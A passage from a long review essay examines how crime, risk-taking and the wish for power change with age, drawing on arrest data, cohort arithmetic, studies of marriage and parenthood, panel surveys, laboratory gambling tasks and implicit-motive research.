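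Much of the flattening comes from a fall in youth crime. American police made about 2.6 million arrests of people aged 10 to 17 in 1996 and about 500,000 in 2024, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America* (2025). The rate fell by 83 per cent, from 16,700 to 2,891 arrests per 100,000. Juveniles accounted for 19 per cent of all arrests in 1980 and about 7 per cent in 2024. Since 2020 the juvenile rate has risen by 14 per cent while the adult rate has fallen by 7 per cent, but 2020, the first year of the pandemic, was a low starting point.

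Confidential surveys are a useful check on arrest records because they do not depend on whom the police choose to arrest. Oberwittler and Svensson report that self-reported youth crime in the United States and Sweden fell by 35 to 40 per cent between the 1990s and 2015. American youth arrests fell by 75 per cent between 1996 and 2019. The gap may arise partly because the surveys count each pupil who offended in the past year once, while American arrest figures count every arrest. If the remaining offenders also offend less often, arrests fall further than the survey figures. Changes in how the authorities treat young offenders probably explain another part of the gap. In England and Wales, the number of young people entering the justice system for the first time fell by almost 90 per cent between 2007 and 2019, after a new policy in 2008 aimed to keep many of them out of it. Oberwittler and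 Svensson think it very unlikely that changes in behaviour alone explain so large a fall.

Teenagers did become less violent in many countries, though. In an international school survey, the share of boys who had been in at least three physical fights in the past year fell in 35 of 36 countries after 2002. By 2022, the average fall was 34 per cent.

According to Oberwittler and Svensson, studies in the United States, Sweden and Finland have linked the decline in youth crime mainly to teenagers drinking less alcohol and spending less time hanging around with friends without a plan or an adult. These changes accounted for more of the decline than any other factor in the surveys, including relations with parents and school. Researchers are less sure why teenagers stay in more, and they disagree about the role of the internet.

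A change this large within 20 or 30 years is unlikely to have a biological cause. It shows that how much crime teenagers commit depends heavily on how they spend their time, but people may still offend less as they grow up.

### How a peak can move when no one's life course changes

Arrest figures for a single year include people from many generations. If each generation offends less than the one before, the older people in those figures come from generations that offended more at every age. This makes arrests appear to peak at a later age than they do within a single generation.

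Suppose that people born in year *b* offend at age *a* at a rate *L*(*b*) × *g*(*a*), where *L* is the overall level for their birth cohort and *g* is the gamma curve starting at age 10, with a shape of 3 and a scale of 4 years. Every cohort then offends most at 18. If *L* falls exponentially at a rate *r* per birth year, then in any one calendar year, people who are a year older have a level higher by a factor of *e*^*r*, because they were born a year earlier. The offending rate at age *a* in that year is therefore proportional to (*a* − 10)² × *e*^(−(*a* − 10) × (1/4 − *r*)). This is another gamma curve that peaks at age 10 + 2/(1/4 − *r*).

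With no change between cohorts, the snapshot peaks at 18, the same age at which each person's own rate peaks. If the level falls at 5 per cent per birth year, the snapshot peaks at 10 + 2/0.20, or 20. At 10 per cent, it peaks at 10 + 2/0.15, or about 23. In the table, the rate at 18 is set to 100 in each column.

| Age | One person's life | Snapshot, level falling 5% per birth year | Snapshot, level falling 10% per birth year |
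|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 83 | 71 | 61 |
| 18 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 95 | 105 | 116 |
| 23 | 76 | 97 | 125 |
| 30 | 31 | 57 | 103 |
| 40 | 6 | 17 | 52 |

In the last column, 30-year-olds offend slightly more than 18-year-olds, although each of them offends less than a third as often as they did at 18. A reader who treated this snapshot as a record of how individuals change with age would wrongly conclude that people do not calm down in their twenties.

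The American juvenile arrest rate fell by an average of about 6 per cent a year between 1996 and 2024. In the example, a fall of 6 per cent per birth year would move the peak only to about age 21, and moving it to 32 would take a fall of about 16 per cent. The example uses an invented curve and a perfectly steady decline, so it can't rule out that differences between cohorts account for the whole shift. But higher arrest rates in midlife have probably contributed too. *Has Postponed Entry into Adult Roles Modified U.S. Age-Crime Curves?* attributes the flatter curves to them as well as to the steep fall among teenagers. *Rethinking one of criminology's 'brute facts'* (Matthews and Minton, 2017) found a similar pattern in Scottish convictions from 1989 to 2011. Young men's convictions fell, while convictions of people between their mid-twenties and mid-forties rose, proportionally more for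 women than for men.

Following each birth cohort separately is the best way to find out whether people still offend less after their teens. *The age–crime curve is dead, long live the age–crime curve!* did this and found the decline in most offences. It attributes the later peaks for burglary and theft to differences in how much each cohort offends overall, as in the worked example. The evidence for this explanation was more ambiguous for aggravated assault, so the age at which people commit it may really have shifted.

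Oberwittler and Svensson review two studies that followed individuals and reached similar conclusions. In Chicago, Neil and Sampson found that people born in 1995 were about half as likely to be arrested in adolescence as people born 15 years earlier, but arrests peaked in late adolescence in both groups. In Sweden, Sivertsson, Nilsson and Bäckman followed more than 500,000 convicted offenders born between 1960 and 1984 until age 30. In each successive cohort, men's offending still peaked in adolescence and then declined. The youngest generations can't be tested this way yet, since people who were 15 in 2023 will not turn 30 until 2038.

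The same arithmetic applies to South Korea. Lu's model treats a cohort effect as a departure from what age and calendar year together would predict. If the model uses the logarithm of the arrest rate, a constant percentage decline from each birth year to the next would not count as a departure, so her adjustment could leave that decline in the age curve. But to move a peak from 18 to 47 in the worked example, the decline would have to be about 20 per cent per birth year, which would make today's 47-year-olds more than 300 times as violent at any given age as people born 30 years later. Differences between generations therefore can't plausibly explain most of South Korea's late peaks.

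### What changes as offenders grow up

Sweeten, Piquero and Steinberg (2013), in *Age and the Explanation of Crime, Revisited*, examined how far other changes in individuals' lives could explain why they offend less as they get older. They used seven years of interviews with more than 1,300 serious young offenders from Phoenix and Philadelphia, whose average age at the start was 16 and a half. They estimated how steeply offending fell between ages 15 and 25, then estimated it again while holding constant 40 things that had changed in the participants' lives. Any remaining decline would be the direct effect of age that Hirschi and Gottfredson had proposed.

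The 40 variables together explained 69 per cent of the decline. On their own, the variables from social learning theory, such as antisocial friends and gang membership, explained 49 per cent. Strain, which included homelessness and being a victim of crime, explained 40 per cent, according to ASU News. Social ties such as relationships, children and school explained 26 per cent, and psychological maturity, including impulse control, explained 24 per cent. The young people's opinions of the legal system's fairness explained only 3 per cent. The separate figures add up to more than 100 per cent because the changes overlap. For example, a young man who leaves a gang is also less likely to get beaten up, so social learning and strain both explain some of the same drop in offending.

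The result is strong evidence against the claim that social and psychological variables cannot account for the age pattern, but weaker evidence about what causes the decline. Losing touch with criminal friends may lead a man to stop offending, or it may happen because he has stopped, and the variables would explain the decline equally well either way. The 69 per cent also does not measure the social share of the decline, because one of the psychological variables, impulse control, may improve as the brain matures.

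The remaining 31 per cent is equally hard to interpret, because it could be a direct effect of age or the effect of something the interviews did not measure or measured badly. Gary Sweeten told ASU News that he had expected to explain all of the age effect and was surprised that some remained. All the participants had committed serious offences, so the percentages may be different for the many teenagers who only shoplift once or twice.

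Sampson and Laub's study of delinquent Boston boys follows them from age 7 to 70, so it can show what happens in middle age, which seven years of interviews cannot. Sampson and Laub used the study to challenge Moffitt's typology. *Life-Course Desisters?* reports that crime eventually declined in every group of these men, and that neither childhood characteristics nor family background predicted the long-term course of a man's offending.

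These men all belonged to roughly one generation, so differences between generations can't explain the decline. They were in reform school as boys in the 1940s, so they were mostly in their fifties during the 1980s, when American arrests were rising. Their offending fell against the national trend, which counts against a general drop in crime as the explanation. The study is some of the best evidence that people who were violent or dishonest when young eventually offend less, but it covers one group of men in one city and doesn't show when or why any particular man stopped.

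### Marriage and parenthood

Sampson and Laub attributed much of the decline in offending to marriage. *Does Marriage Reduce Crime?* (Sampson, Laub and Wimer, 2006) presented their weighted comparison of married and unmarried years. A later review with the same main title examined 58 studies. Most found that people offend less when married, more consistently among men, and the link was particularly strong in studies that considered the quality of the relationship. But the review concluded that none had shown directly that marriage was the cause.

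The main difficulty is the timing of the decline in offending. Lyngstad and Skardhamar (2013) point out that couples usually become attached well before they marry. If attachment restrains a man, his offending should fall several years before the wedding. It should also fall before the wedding if something else restrains him, because a man who has already "cleaned up his act" is a more attractive husband. In both cases, comparing married and unmarried years makes marriage look like the cause.

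In *Family Formation and Crime*, Massenkoff and Rose (2022) linked criminal charges in Washington State to marriage records and records of about a million births, which gave them enough data to see clearly when arrests fell. They compared people who married at a given age with people of the same age who married later, so that the ordinary decline with age would cancel out. Arrests of both men and women fell by about half in the three years before the wedding and then stayed flat.

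The wedding itself therefore seems to change little, at least in Washington. This seriously weakens the idea that a wife's supervision reforms a man after he marries, although the relationship that led to the wedding may still have an effect. The marriage records covered only couples who had a child together at some point, so pregnancy may also explain some of the fall before the wedding.

Pregnancy had a much sharper effect. Mothers' arrests dropped within the first few months of pregnancy and were still about half their earlier level three years after the birth. Men's arrests for property, drug and drink-driving offences fell by around 20 per cent, mostly six or seven months before the birth, when many would have just learned of the pregnancy. Their arrests showed no sign of declining before then, so it is unlikely that they were already settling down for other reasons.

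Massenkoff and Rose also compared the parents with others whose children were stillborn. The numbers were small, but having a living child was still associated with fewer arrests for most offences. The lasting declines occurred only with a first child and almost entirely among unmarried parents. Most unmarried parents separate within five years, so supervision by a partner is unlikely to be the main reason the declines lasted. Massenkoff and Rose think becoming a parent may permanently change what people want. If so, parenthood is a better example than marriage of the turning points Sampson and Laub proposed.

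Men's arrests for domestic violence jumped when their child was born, from fewer than 10 a month per 10,000 men just before the pregnancy to about 15 just after the birth. Of the unmarried first-time fathers, 8 per cent were arrested for domestic violence within two years. The increase offset about half of the fall in men's other arrests. It does not prove that fatherhood makes men more controlling, because couples who live together with a new baby have more occasions for violence at home, and victims may be more willing to call the police. But a man could shift from crimes such as car theft to domestic violence, and a single curve for all offences would hide that change.

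### Policing and lawful domination

Matthews and Minton argue that figures like theirs are best understood as a record of official reactions to offending. For example, the Council on Criminal Justice reports that American arrests for drug offences fell by about half between 2019 and 2024 among both adults and juveniles. The figures alone can't show how much of the fall came from less drug use and how much from less enforcement.

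Policing would distort the age-crime curve most if offenders' chance of being caught depended on their age. Teenagers who commit crimes in groups on the street are easy to catch, while a 50-year-old who cheats his customers may go unnoticed for years. If older offenders are better at avoiding arrest, the records exaggerate how much people reform. Surveys avoid this problem, but Oberwittler and Svensson note that they tend to miss the most serious young offenders. Most long-running surveys also cover only pupils, so they can confirm the fall in youth crime but not the decline in offending during adulthood.

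Arrests are also a poor measure of dominance. Many offences have little to do with rank, and a teenager who steals a phone may just want the phone. Robbery and assault are more closely related to dominance, since they involve force or threats, but older people can coerce others in many ways that aren't crimes. A manager can threaten to sack an employee, and a landlord can refuse to renew a lease. People gain these powers as they acquire jobs and property, mostly at the ages when their risk of arrest is falling. The imaginary man who runs a department of sixty people has not been arrested since his one arrest for fighting, and his record would be the same if he kept his position by intimidating his staff.

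## Risk-taking in surveys and in laboratory tasks

Most of the risks people take are legal, so arrest records don't include them. Surveys and laboratory tasks cover some of these risks. In surveys, older adults rate themselves as less willing to take risks than younger adults do, but when researchers offer them gambles in the laboratory, both groups accept about the same number on average.

### The German panel

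The German Socio-Economic Panel interviews members of the same households every year. *Stability and Change in Risk-Taking Propensity Across the Adult Life Span* (Josef, Richter and colleagues, 2016) used its data on 44,076 people aged 18 to 85, who rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 in up to nine surveys between 2004 and 2014. A smaller group of 11,903 also rated, at least twice, their willingness to take risks in driving, money, recreation, work, health and dealings with other people.

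General willingness to take risks was on average 0.17 points lower for every ten years of age. The drop was steepest between 20 and 30, at 0.23 points. These are small differences on an 11-point scale. At the average rate, the rating drops by 0.85 points between 20 and 70, about as much as the 0.81-point gap between men and women. The rating of the imaginary man born in 1956 fell from 8 to 3, almost six times as much.

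His path is unusual but possible, because individuals changed in different ways. The correlation between people's general ratings in 2004 and 2014 was 0.47, and ratings were least stable among the young and the old. By comparison, many personality traits have correlations above 0.7 over one to five years. The average can therefore decline slightly while some people become much more cautious and others become bolder.

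The decline also had a different pattern in each area of life. The middle column of the table shows differences between people of different ages, and the last column shows changes in the same people over time.

| Area | Older compared with younger people | The same people over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Highest at 20 to 30, then an accelerating fall | Rose, though less in old age |
| Money | Slight fall until about 55, then steeper | Very small change at every age |
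| Recreation | Steepest fall before about 40 | Fell, least at about 40 |
| Work | Fell until about 65 | Fell most at about 50 |
| Health | Slight fall until about 55, then steeper | Very small change at every age |
| Dealings with people | Fell by 0.16 points a decade, the smallest drop | Very small change at every age |

Interviewing the same people repeatedly helps separate the effect of age from that of birth year, because a person's birth year never changes. Suppose in 2004 the 48-year-olds average 5.0 and the 58-year-olds average 4.8. If ageing causes the gap, the younger group should average 4.8 when they turn 58 in 2014. If generational differences cause it, they should still average 5.0.

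Josef and colleagues made this comparison for successive five-year birth cohorts, drawing each cohort's change over time as an arrow on a graph of ratings against age. If ageing explained the whole pattern, each arrow would end where the next one began. For general willingness to take risks, they mostly did. A change that affected everyone during those ten years could still have cancelled out a difference between generations, but only if the two were almost the same size.

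After 60, people hardly changed their ratings during the study, yet the older groups still rated themselves less willing to take risks than the younger ones did. Josef and colleagues suggest that the boldest people die earlier or drop out of the survey. If so, 80-year-olds look cautious partly because some of the boldest are missing, and a single survey would exaggerate how much ageing changes people late in life. The small changes after 60 fit the gentler late decline that Dohmen and colleagues found in this panel and a Dutch one.

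For driving, the two comparisons even give opposite results. Older people rated themselves as more cautious drivers than younger people did, but individuals rated themselves as bolder as the years passed. Josef and colleagues speculate that drivers become more confident with experience. That can't be the whole explanation, because older drivers would then have rated themselves as bolder than younger ones did in 2004. Either later generations were bolder to begin with, or something made drivers of all ages bolder between 2004 and 2014.

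The panel also provides a partial test of the idea that people become cautious because they have more to lose. Changes in people's willingness to take risks had practically no correlation with changes in their income, but were more strongly correlated with changes in their personality. People who became more open to new experience or more outgoing tended to become more willing to take risks, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.22, and people who became more anxious and moody tended to become less willing. However, income is only one of the things a person can lose, and someone whose salary stayed the same may have bought a house or had children in the meantime.

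### Other countries

*Life-Course Trajectories of Risk-Taking Propensity* checked whether the decline appears in other panels. It fitted the same set of statistical models to each of 26 samples, all with at least three rounds of interviews, and then pooled the results. This avoids comparing studies that analysed their data differently. Bagaïni (2023), in *Measuring Risk Preference*, reports that the pooled decline was steeper for recreational risks than for health risks, and that the effect of age was generally smaller than the difference between men and women.

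The gap between men's and women's ratings hardly depended on age. This fits poorly with any theory in which competition for mates makes young men especially reckless, since we would then expect a large gap among the young that shrinks with age. But the samples are not ideal for testing this, because 14 of the 26 come from one survey of people aged 50 and over in Europe and Israel, which covered only financial risk.

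*Propensity for Risk Taking* (Mata, Josef and Hertwig, 2016) used answers from 147,118 people in 77 countries. Interviewers described a person for whom adventure, risks and an exciting life are important, and asked respondents how much they resembled that person on a six-point scale. Older people reported less resemblance in the vast majority of countries, with exceptions such as Nigeria and Mali.

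Mata, Josef and Hertwig then tested whether the decline depends on how hard life is in a country. They combined the murder rate, national income per person, inequality, infant mortality, life expectancy, and the ratio of boys to girls in primary school into an index of hardship. In countries with more hardship, young adults were more willing to take risks and the difference between young and old was smaller. The correlation between hardship and a flatter decline was 0.56, so hardship accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation between countries in the effect of age.

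The researchers expected this result from life-history theory, which predicts that people who can't rely on a long and secure life will keep taking risks for longer. But the study compared people of different ages rather than following the same people over time, so the result could also arise because generations differ more in some countries than in others. In a country that became rich within two generations, grandparents who grew up poor may put security first while their grandchildren look for excitement. Grandparents and grandchildren had more similar childhoods in a country that stayed poor, so their answers should be more similar too.

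Family life and work may explain part of the decline found in the survey. When Mata, Josef and Hertwig adjusted for whether people had children, a spouse, a job and a primary education, the estimated effect of age shrank by about 28 per cent. Parents gave lower ratings than childless people of the same age, and married people lower ratings than unmarried ones. As with marriage and crime, cautious people may be more likely to settle down in the first place. Most of the age difference remained after these adjustments, so it is not only because older people are more often married with children.

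### Two kinds of task

In some tasks, the experimenter tells people the odds. Josef and colleagues gave a task of this kind to 433 members of the German panel. Each person chose between a lottery with an even chance of winning €300 or nothing and a smaller sum for certain. The certain sum started at zero and rose by €10 each time the person chose the lottery, up to €190. One participant in seven received real money.

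The lottery pays €150 on average, so a person who takes a certain €90 instead gives up €60 of expected winnings to avoid the uncertainty. The sum at which someone switches from the lottery to the certain payment is called their certainty equivalent, and a lower one means more aversion to risk. Participants aged 18 to 30 switched at €93.60 on average, and those aged 70 to 85 at €44.70.

This is a big difference, and it agrees with the survey answers. But it may exaggerate how cautious the oldest participants were, because the certain sum started low and went up only while the person kept choosing the lottery. Anyone who misunderstood the offer, or just wanted to finish, would switch early and look extremely cautious. In a trust game, 646 people from the same panel decided how much money to give a stranger who might return some of it. Willingness to take that risk was fairly stable across adulthood.

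In other tasks, people have to learn the odds from experience. Suppose a player can press one of two buttons without being told what they do. The left button always gives 3 points. The right button gives 10 points half the time and nothing otherwise, so it averages 5. One player in four will get nothing from her first two presses of the right button. If she then stops pressing it, she will appear to dislike risk, although she may only have concluded from bad luck that the right button gives fewer points.

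Poor learning can also make people look bold. Suppose the right-hand button usually pays 5 points but takes away 50 points one time in ten, so that it loses half a point on average. A player who forgets the occasional losses will keep pressing it. The simulated balloon task also requires learning from experience, since players can find out how far it is safe to pump only by pumping.

### What the tasks find in adults

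A 2011 meta-analysis by Mata and colleagues found no overall effect of age on risk-taking in tasks, but it found some signs of an age difference in tasks that people had to learn from experience. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aging and Economic Preferences*, repeated the analysis with newer studies, using 193 results from 39,832 people and including only tasks about money.

The average correlation between age and risk-taking was −0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.02. Small studies can miss a real correlation, so the researchers also ran a test that ruled out a correlation as large as 0.1 in either direction, the smallest they considered important. The average has stayed between −0.07 and −0.01 since 2010 as new studies have come in.

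That average includes very different situations. When people could only gain money, older people took slightly fewer risks, with a correlation of −0.06, and the researchers could not rule out a true correlation as strong as −0.1. They found no clear difference between tasks with stated odds and tasks where people learned the odds from experience. The 2011 meta-analysis had found a difference, and the researchers attributed the change mainly to the newer studies. They still could not rule out a small decline in risk-taking with age when people learned the odds from experience.

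### Gambling for gains

In *Risk Taking for Potential Reward Decreases across the Lifespan* (2016), Rutledge, Smittenaar and colleagues used a smartphone game to look for effects too small for an ordinary laboratory study to detect. In the game, 25,189 players aged 18 to 69 each made 30 choices between a certain result and a gamble with two equally likely results. In one choice, the player could take 45 points or gamble on getting either 95 points or nothing, which was worth 47.5 points on average.

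In choices like this, where players could gain but not lose, each age group gambled less often than the next younger one. The correlation between age and gambling was −0.103, and the oldest players took about 8 per cent fewer risks than the youngest. Age made no difference when players chose between a certain loss and a gamble that would bring either a bigger loss or none. When a gamble could bring either a gain or a loss, older players gambled very slightly more.

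The results make it unlikely that older players simply made more mistakes. When similar options came up twice, players made the same choice 70 per cent of the time, whatever their age. The decline was also similar in people with and without university degrees, and on both main types of phone.

Rutledge and colleagues used a mathematical model to investigate the cause of the decline. In the model, people partly weigh up the value of the two options and are partly drawn automatically to the one with the possible reward. If *q* is the probability of gambling that comes from weighing up the options, and *β* is the strength of the automatic attraction, the total probability of gambling is *β* + (1 − *β*) × *q* when *β* is positive. Someone who values the two options equally has a *q* of 0.5. They would gamble 55 per cent of the time with a *β* of 0.1, and only 51 per cent with a *β* of 0.02.

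Attraction to a possible win fell more with age (correlations of −0.090 in men and −0.064 in women) than willingness to accept uncertainty did (−0.034 and −0.024). If the model is right, older people gamble less mainly because a possible win attracts them less, rather than because uncertainty bothers them more. Rutledge and colleagues link the change to an age-related loss of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, though they did not measure dopamine in the players.

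*Age-dependent Pavlovian biases influence motor decision-making* found a similar difference between gains and losses. Gambling for rewards fell with age (correlation −0.186), while gambling in trials with punishments fell much less (−0.053). In the punishment trials, older players gambled more than younger ones when the gamble was a very bad bet and less when it was a fair one. Averaging all the trials into a single measure of risk-taking would hide both differences.

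Players of the smartphone game won only points. They also chose to download it, so they may not be typical of their age. Each was tested at only one age, so the difference between older and younger players could also be generational. But a generational difference would have to affect choices about gains and not losses. If older players were less used to computer games, for example, that should have affected both.

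### Adolescents

The German panel begins at 18, so it can't show whether risk-taking peaks before then. Laboratory tasks with teenagers have produced conflicting results. In *Adolescents’ heightened risk-seeking in a probabilistic gambling task*, participants chose between gambles with a wider or narrower spread of possible outcomes. Those aged 12 to 15 picked the riskier gamble significantly more often than adults did, and risky choices peaked at about 14, earlier than the classic late-teen peak in offending.

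A different task produced the opposite pattern. *Valence biases in reinforcement learning shift across adolescence and modulate subsequent memory* reports that participants in the middle of its age range made the most cautious choices. To check whether they had happened to recruit unusually careful teenagers, the researchers looked at a questionnaire the participants had also filled in. Self-rated risk-taking rose until about age 15 and then declined, as in earlier studies, so the age group that was most cautious in the task rated itself as the most risk-taking. The correlation between the two measures was only −0.12, which is not distinguishable from zero in a sample of about 60.

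Defoe and colleagues' 2015 meta-analysis compared adolescents with both children and adults. According to Josef and colleagues, its results also depended on how risk-taking was measured. A teenage peak in real-life recklessness therefore doesn't have to mean that teenagers prefer riskier bets in a laboratory, where they have no car and no friends watching them.

### Why self-ratings and choices disagree

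One reason is that many tasks measure individuals poorly. A cautious person who happens to feel lucky on the day of the experiment may score as bold. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that does not come from random error. In their 2025 review, Bagaïni and colleagues estimated that it averages 0.61 for self-ratings and 0.25 for tasks.

Random error in a measure weakens its correlation with age. Because researchers know people's ages almost exactly, the observed correlation should be the true one multiplied by the square root of the measure's reliability. If the true correlation were −0.2, the observed correlation would be −0.16 for a typical self-rating and −0.10 for a typical task. Poor reliability could therefore make the decline look considerably weaker in tasks than in self-ratings.

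The tasks' low reliability can't easily explain why the decline is missing. With a reliability of 0.25, the average correlation of −0.02 between age and risk-taking in tasks would correspond to a true correlation of only −0.04, and even the lower end of the confidence interval would correspond to −0.12. This correction is rough because the reliability estimate comes from a different set of tasks. But averaging over nearly 40,000 people removes much of the random error that makes a single person's score uncertain, so a strong decline should still be visible.

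Unreliability also does not explain why self-ratings and tasks agree so little about individuals. If they measured exactly the same trait, their reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25 should produce a correlation of about 0.39, the square root of 0.61 × 0.25. The actual correlation is about 0.1 or less, and Bagaïni found no support for low reliability as the explanation. Self-ratings and tasks must therefore measure partly different things.

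Some tasks also measure learning and memory, which change with age for reasons unrelated to boldness. Tisdall and colleagues ran many versions of their analysis, each adjusting for a different combination of other characteristics. In about half of the versions for the balloon task, older people took more risks. Most of the versions that adjusted for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind briefly, found no significant effect of age. This supports the view that some age differences in the balloon task come from memory. Memory is a weaker explanation for the disagreement as a whole, because lotteries with stated odds don't require people to remember anything, and they show no consistent decline either.

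Small stakes may keep people from behaving as they would in life, but paying participants properly would probably not remove the disagreement. Bagaïni and colleagues found in their 2023 meta-analysis that the effect of age did not depend significantly on whether the money was real or imaginary. Gambling for gains also declined clearly with age in both the German lottery, which offered up to €300, and the smartphone game, which offered nothing. Choices about life-changing sums might still show a steeper decline, but no experimenter can ethically ask pensioners to bet their savings. The same uncertainty applies when experimenters give lotteries to language models, which have no savings.

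Tasks also cover a narrower range of risks than surveys do. Those in the 2025 review all concerned financial matters such as investment, gambling and insurance, whereas the ratings also covered driving, health and other parts of life. Self-rated willingness to take risks falls with age even for financial matters. Still, the gap between surveys and tasks narrows when the risks compared are similar. People who think of themselves as risk-takers may have in mind chances to win something, and tasks about gains do show a small decline with age.

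The self-ratings could also be inaccurate if people describe themselves as they think someone their age should be. A 75-year-old may give himself a 3 because people expect the old to be careful. Gregory Samanez-Larkin, one of Josef's co-authors, warned in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Risk-Taking Propensity Changes, Especially in Young Adulthood and in Older Age* that people often assume dramatic changes with age because of stereotypes.

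Tisdall and colleagues had some evidence on this because they also asked friends and relatives to describe the participants. They compared real pairs of participants and informants with artificial pairs, in which the informant had described someone else. If informants had relied only on age stereotypes, the artificial pairs should have agreed about as well as the real ones, at least when the informant had described someone close to the participant's age. The real pairs agreed better, and the informants' ratings reflected more than the participants' demographic characteristics.

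This shows that the ratings contain real information about individuals, but it doesn't rule out a stereotype that shifts everyone's rating by the same amount. A woman may know that her father is bolder than his brother and still rate both a point lower because they are old. A language model trained on such descriptions would have the same difficulty telling old people's caution from what others expect of them.

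Self-ratings may also fall because older people have fewer opportunities to take risks. When people rate themselves, they probably think back to things they have done. At 20, the imaginary man could think of driving too fast and getting into fights. At 70, he has no job to risk and his friends have stopped going skiing, so he may call himself cautious even if he would still take the same bets. Laboratory tasks remove this difference by offering everyone the same choices.

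The pattern across areas of life fits this explanation fairly well. Willingness to take risks at work falls until about 65, when most people retire, and willingness to take recreational risks drops early. Willingness to take risks in dealings with other people falls least, and Josef and colleagues point out that such dealings are hard to avoid at any age. But people may give up skiing because they have become more cautious, and the surveys don't show whether the caution came before or after they stopped. A better test would follow people whose opportunities change suddenly, when they have hardly aged, for instance by comparing workers' ratings in the years just before and after their factory closes.

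In studies that Bagaïni cites, people who described themselves as more tolerant of risk were more likely to be self-employed and to own shares, and risk preference was also linked to smoking and drinking. Self-ratings are therefore a better guide than laboratory tasks to how someone lives. The tasks are better evidence on the narrower question of whether a person would choose differently if offered the same bet at 25 and at 70, and for most bets the difference appears to be small.

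## The wish for status and power across adulthood

A man who has stopped fighting and become careful with money may still want to be in charge, and may pursue it more quietly. Psychologists have tried to measure the wish for status and power by analysing stories people write and by asking people what they want. Most of these studies found either a modest decline with age or none in ordinary adults. Studies of political leaders and chief executives, who already hold power, have conflicting results.

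### Power in imaginary stories

The psychologist David McClelland and his colleagues thought people can't accurately report their basic motives, so they inferred them from stories people wrote. A participant looks at an ambiguous picture, such as a ship's captain talking to another man, and spends a few minutes writing a story about it. Coders then count the passages that express each motive. People whose characters often try to influence or impress others score high on the implicit power motive, which *Stability of and Changes in Implicit Motives* (Denzinger and Brandstätter, 2018) describes as the need to have an impact on others.

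The power motive is broader than a wish for dominance. Good teachers have an impact on others, as bullies do, and one of the studies in the review counted teaching and psychotherapy among the jobs that arouse the motive. A lower score in old age could therefore mean less interest in controlling people or less interest in helping them.

There is some evidence that the stories reflect motivation. Watching an excerpt from *The Godfather Part II* raised people's power scores. Giving a talk to judges who kept blank faces also raised them, but didn't change scores for achievement or for affiliation (the wish for good relationships). But a measure that a film can change is likely to vary from day to day. When researchers tested 90 people twice, two weeks apart, the correlation between their power scores was only 0.39.

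The table shows findings from cross-sectional studies, which compared different age groups instead of following the same people over time. Cohort effects could therefore explain the results.

| Participants | Ages | Power motive in older participants |
|---|---|---|
| 736 adults | 20 to 80 | Lower |
| 153 adults | 25 to 40 and 65 to 87 | Lower |
| 428 college students | 18 to 36 | Slightly lower (correlation −0.11) |
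| 322 students | 18 to 35 | No difference found |
| 201 adults | 20 to 66 | No significant difference |
| 108 adults | 18 to 32 and 54 to 86 | No significant difference |
| About 1,400 Americans in 1957 and 1,200 in 1976 | 21 and over | In men, hope for power was highest at 35 to 54 |

*Age and gender differences in implicit motives* (Denzinger, Backes and colleagues, 2016) studied 736 people and found that older adults scored lower on power, but also on achievement, affiliation and intimacy. The result doesn't show that they had lost interest in power in particular. Denzinger and colleagues suggest that older people react less strongly to emotional incentives of every kind. Older people may also write less emotional stories, in which case the method would exaggerate the decline in their motives.

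The older participants also scored higher on activity inhibition, which researchers usually measure by counting the word "not" in the stories and interpret as a sign of restraint. If that interpretation is right, an older person who still wants influence may pursue it with more restraint than a younger one.

By contrast, Valero, Nikitin and Freund (2014), in *The effect of age and time perspective on implicit motives*, studied 108 adults and found no significant difference in the power motive between a group averaging 26 years old and one averaging 68. The older group scored higher on achievement, but its members may have been unusually motivated, since the researchers recruited them at Zurich's university for seniors and a social club. The study was also small, with about 54 people in each group, so it would miss a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations about two times in three.

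Valero and colleagues also tested whether having less time ahead changes people's motives. They reused two scenarios from Carstensen's research, moving away alone soon and gaining 20 extra years of healthy life. People who imagined the move then wrote stories with more motive content overall, by 0.58 standard deviations. Valero and colleagues argue that people feel more urgency to satisfy their motives when time is short. We would expect the opposite result if a shorter horizon made people less ambitious.

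However, the effect was not significant for any of the three motives separately, so the experiment provides little evidence about power. The scenarios also differ in more than time. Someone who imagines arriving alone in a new country may think about making friends and coping with problems, and include both in the stories.

The American surveys of 1957 and 1976 suggest that men's interest in power rises until middle age and then falls. A single ambitious generation is unlikely to explain this peak. Men aged 35 to 54 in 1957 were 54 to 73 by 1976, so almost all of them had moved into the oldest group. If their generation had caused the peak, the oldest men should have scored high in 1976, and combining the two surveys would have blurred the peak.

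### Following the same people

Very few researchers have tracked the power motive in the same people over time, and their samples were tiny. Carol Franz tested 48 people at about 31 and again ten years later. Denzinger and Brandstätter report that the power motive fell only in the men, but Valero and colleagues report that the same study found no effect on power. Either way, a study of 48 people that ends at about 41 can't show much about ageing.

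Jenkins followed 62 college-educated women for 14 years. The power motive rose among those whose jobs gave them many chances to influence others, such as teachers and psychotherapists, and fell among those whose jobs gave them few. Denzinger and Brandstätter explain this as learning through reward, in which a woman who enjoys influencing a class, for example, comes to want more influence.

If this explanation is right, holding power strengthens the wish for it, and people who retire may want power less because they no longer get the rewards. But women whose interest in power was already growing may have chosen these jobs or stayed in them longer. We can't tell which explanation is right from the motive at the start of the study, because an interest that was about to grow would have looked the same then as one that was not.

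### What people say they want

Status questionnaires are much easier to give to large numbers of people than story-writing tests. For *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves* (2022), Pick, Ko and colleagues surveyed 15,915 people about seven motives, including status. Participants rated statements such as "It's important to me that others respect my rank or position" from 1 to 7. The average status score was 4.60 in the first wave, before the COVID-19 pandemic, and 4.56 in the second, during its first year.

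Despite its size, the survey is poor evidence about ageing. The average participant was 24 in the first wave and 29 in the second, and many were students. *Family still matters* (Pick, Ko and colleagues, 2022) tested for effects of age on four other motives. Older participants were less interested in finding a new partner, for example.

The survey could still help to test Wilson and Daly's theory that men compete for rank partly because it wins them mates. If the theory is right, the wish for status should fall as interest in new partners does, at least among men. The data are public, so anyone could check this for the ages that the survey covers well.

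The survey does show that the wish for status depends strongly on where people live. In the first wave, the average was 5.81 in Senegal and 3.76 in Spain, a gap of nearly two standard deviations. Some of the gap may come from translation or from how people in each country use rating scales, but it is much larger than any age difference in the studies covered here.

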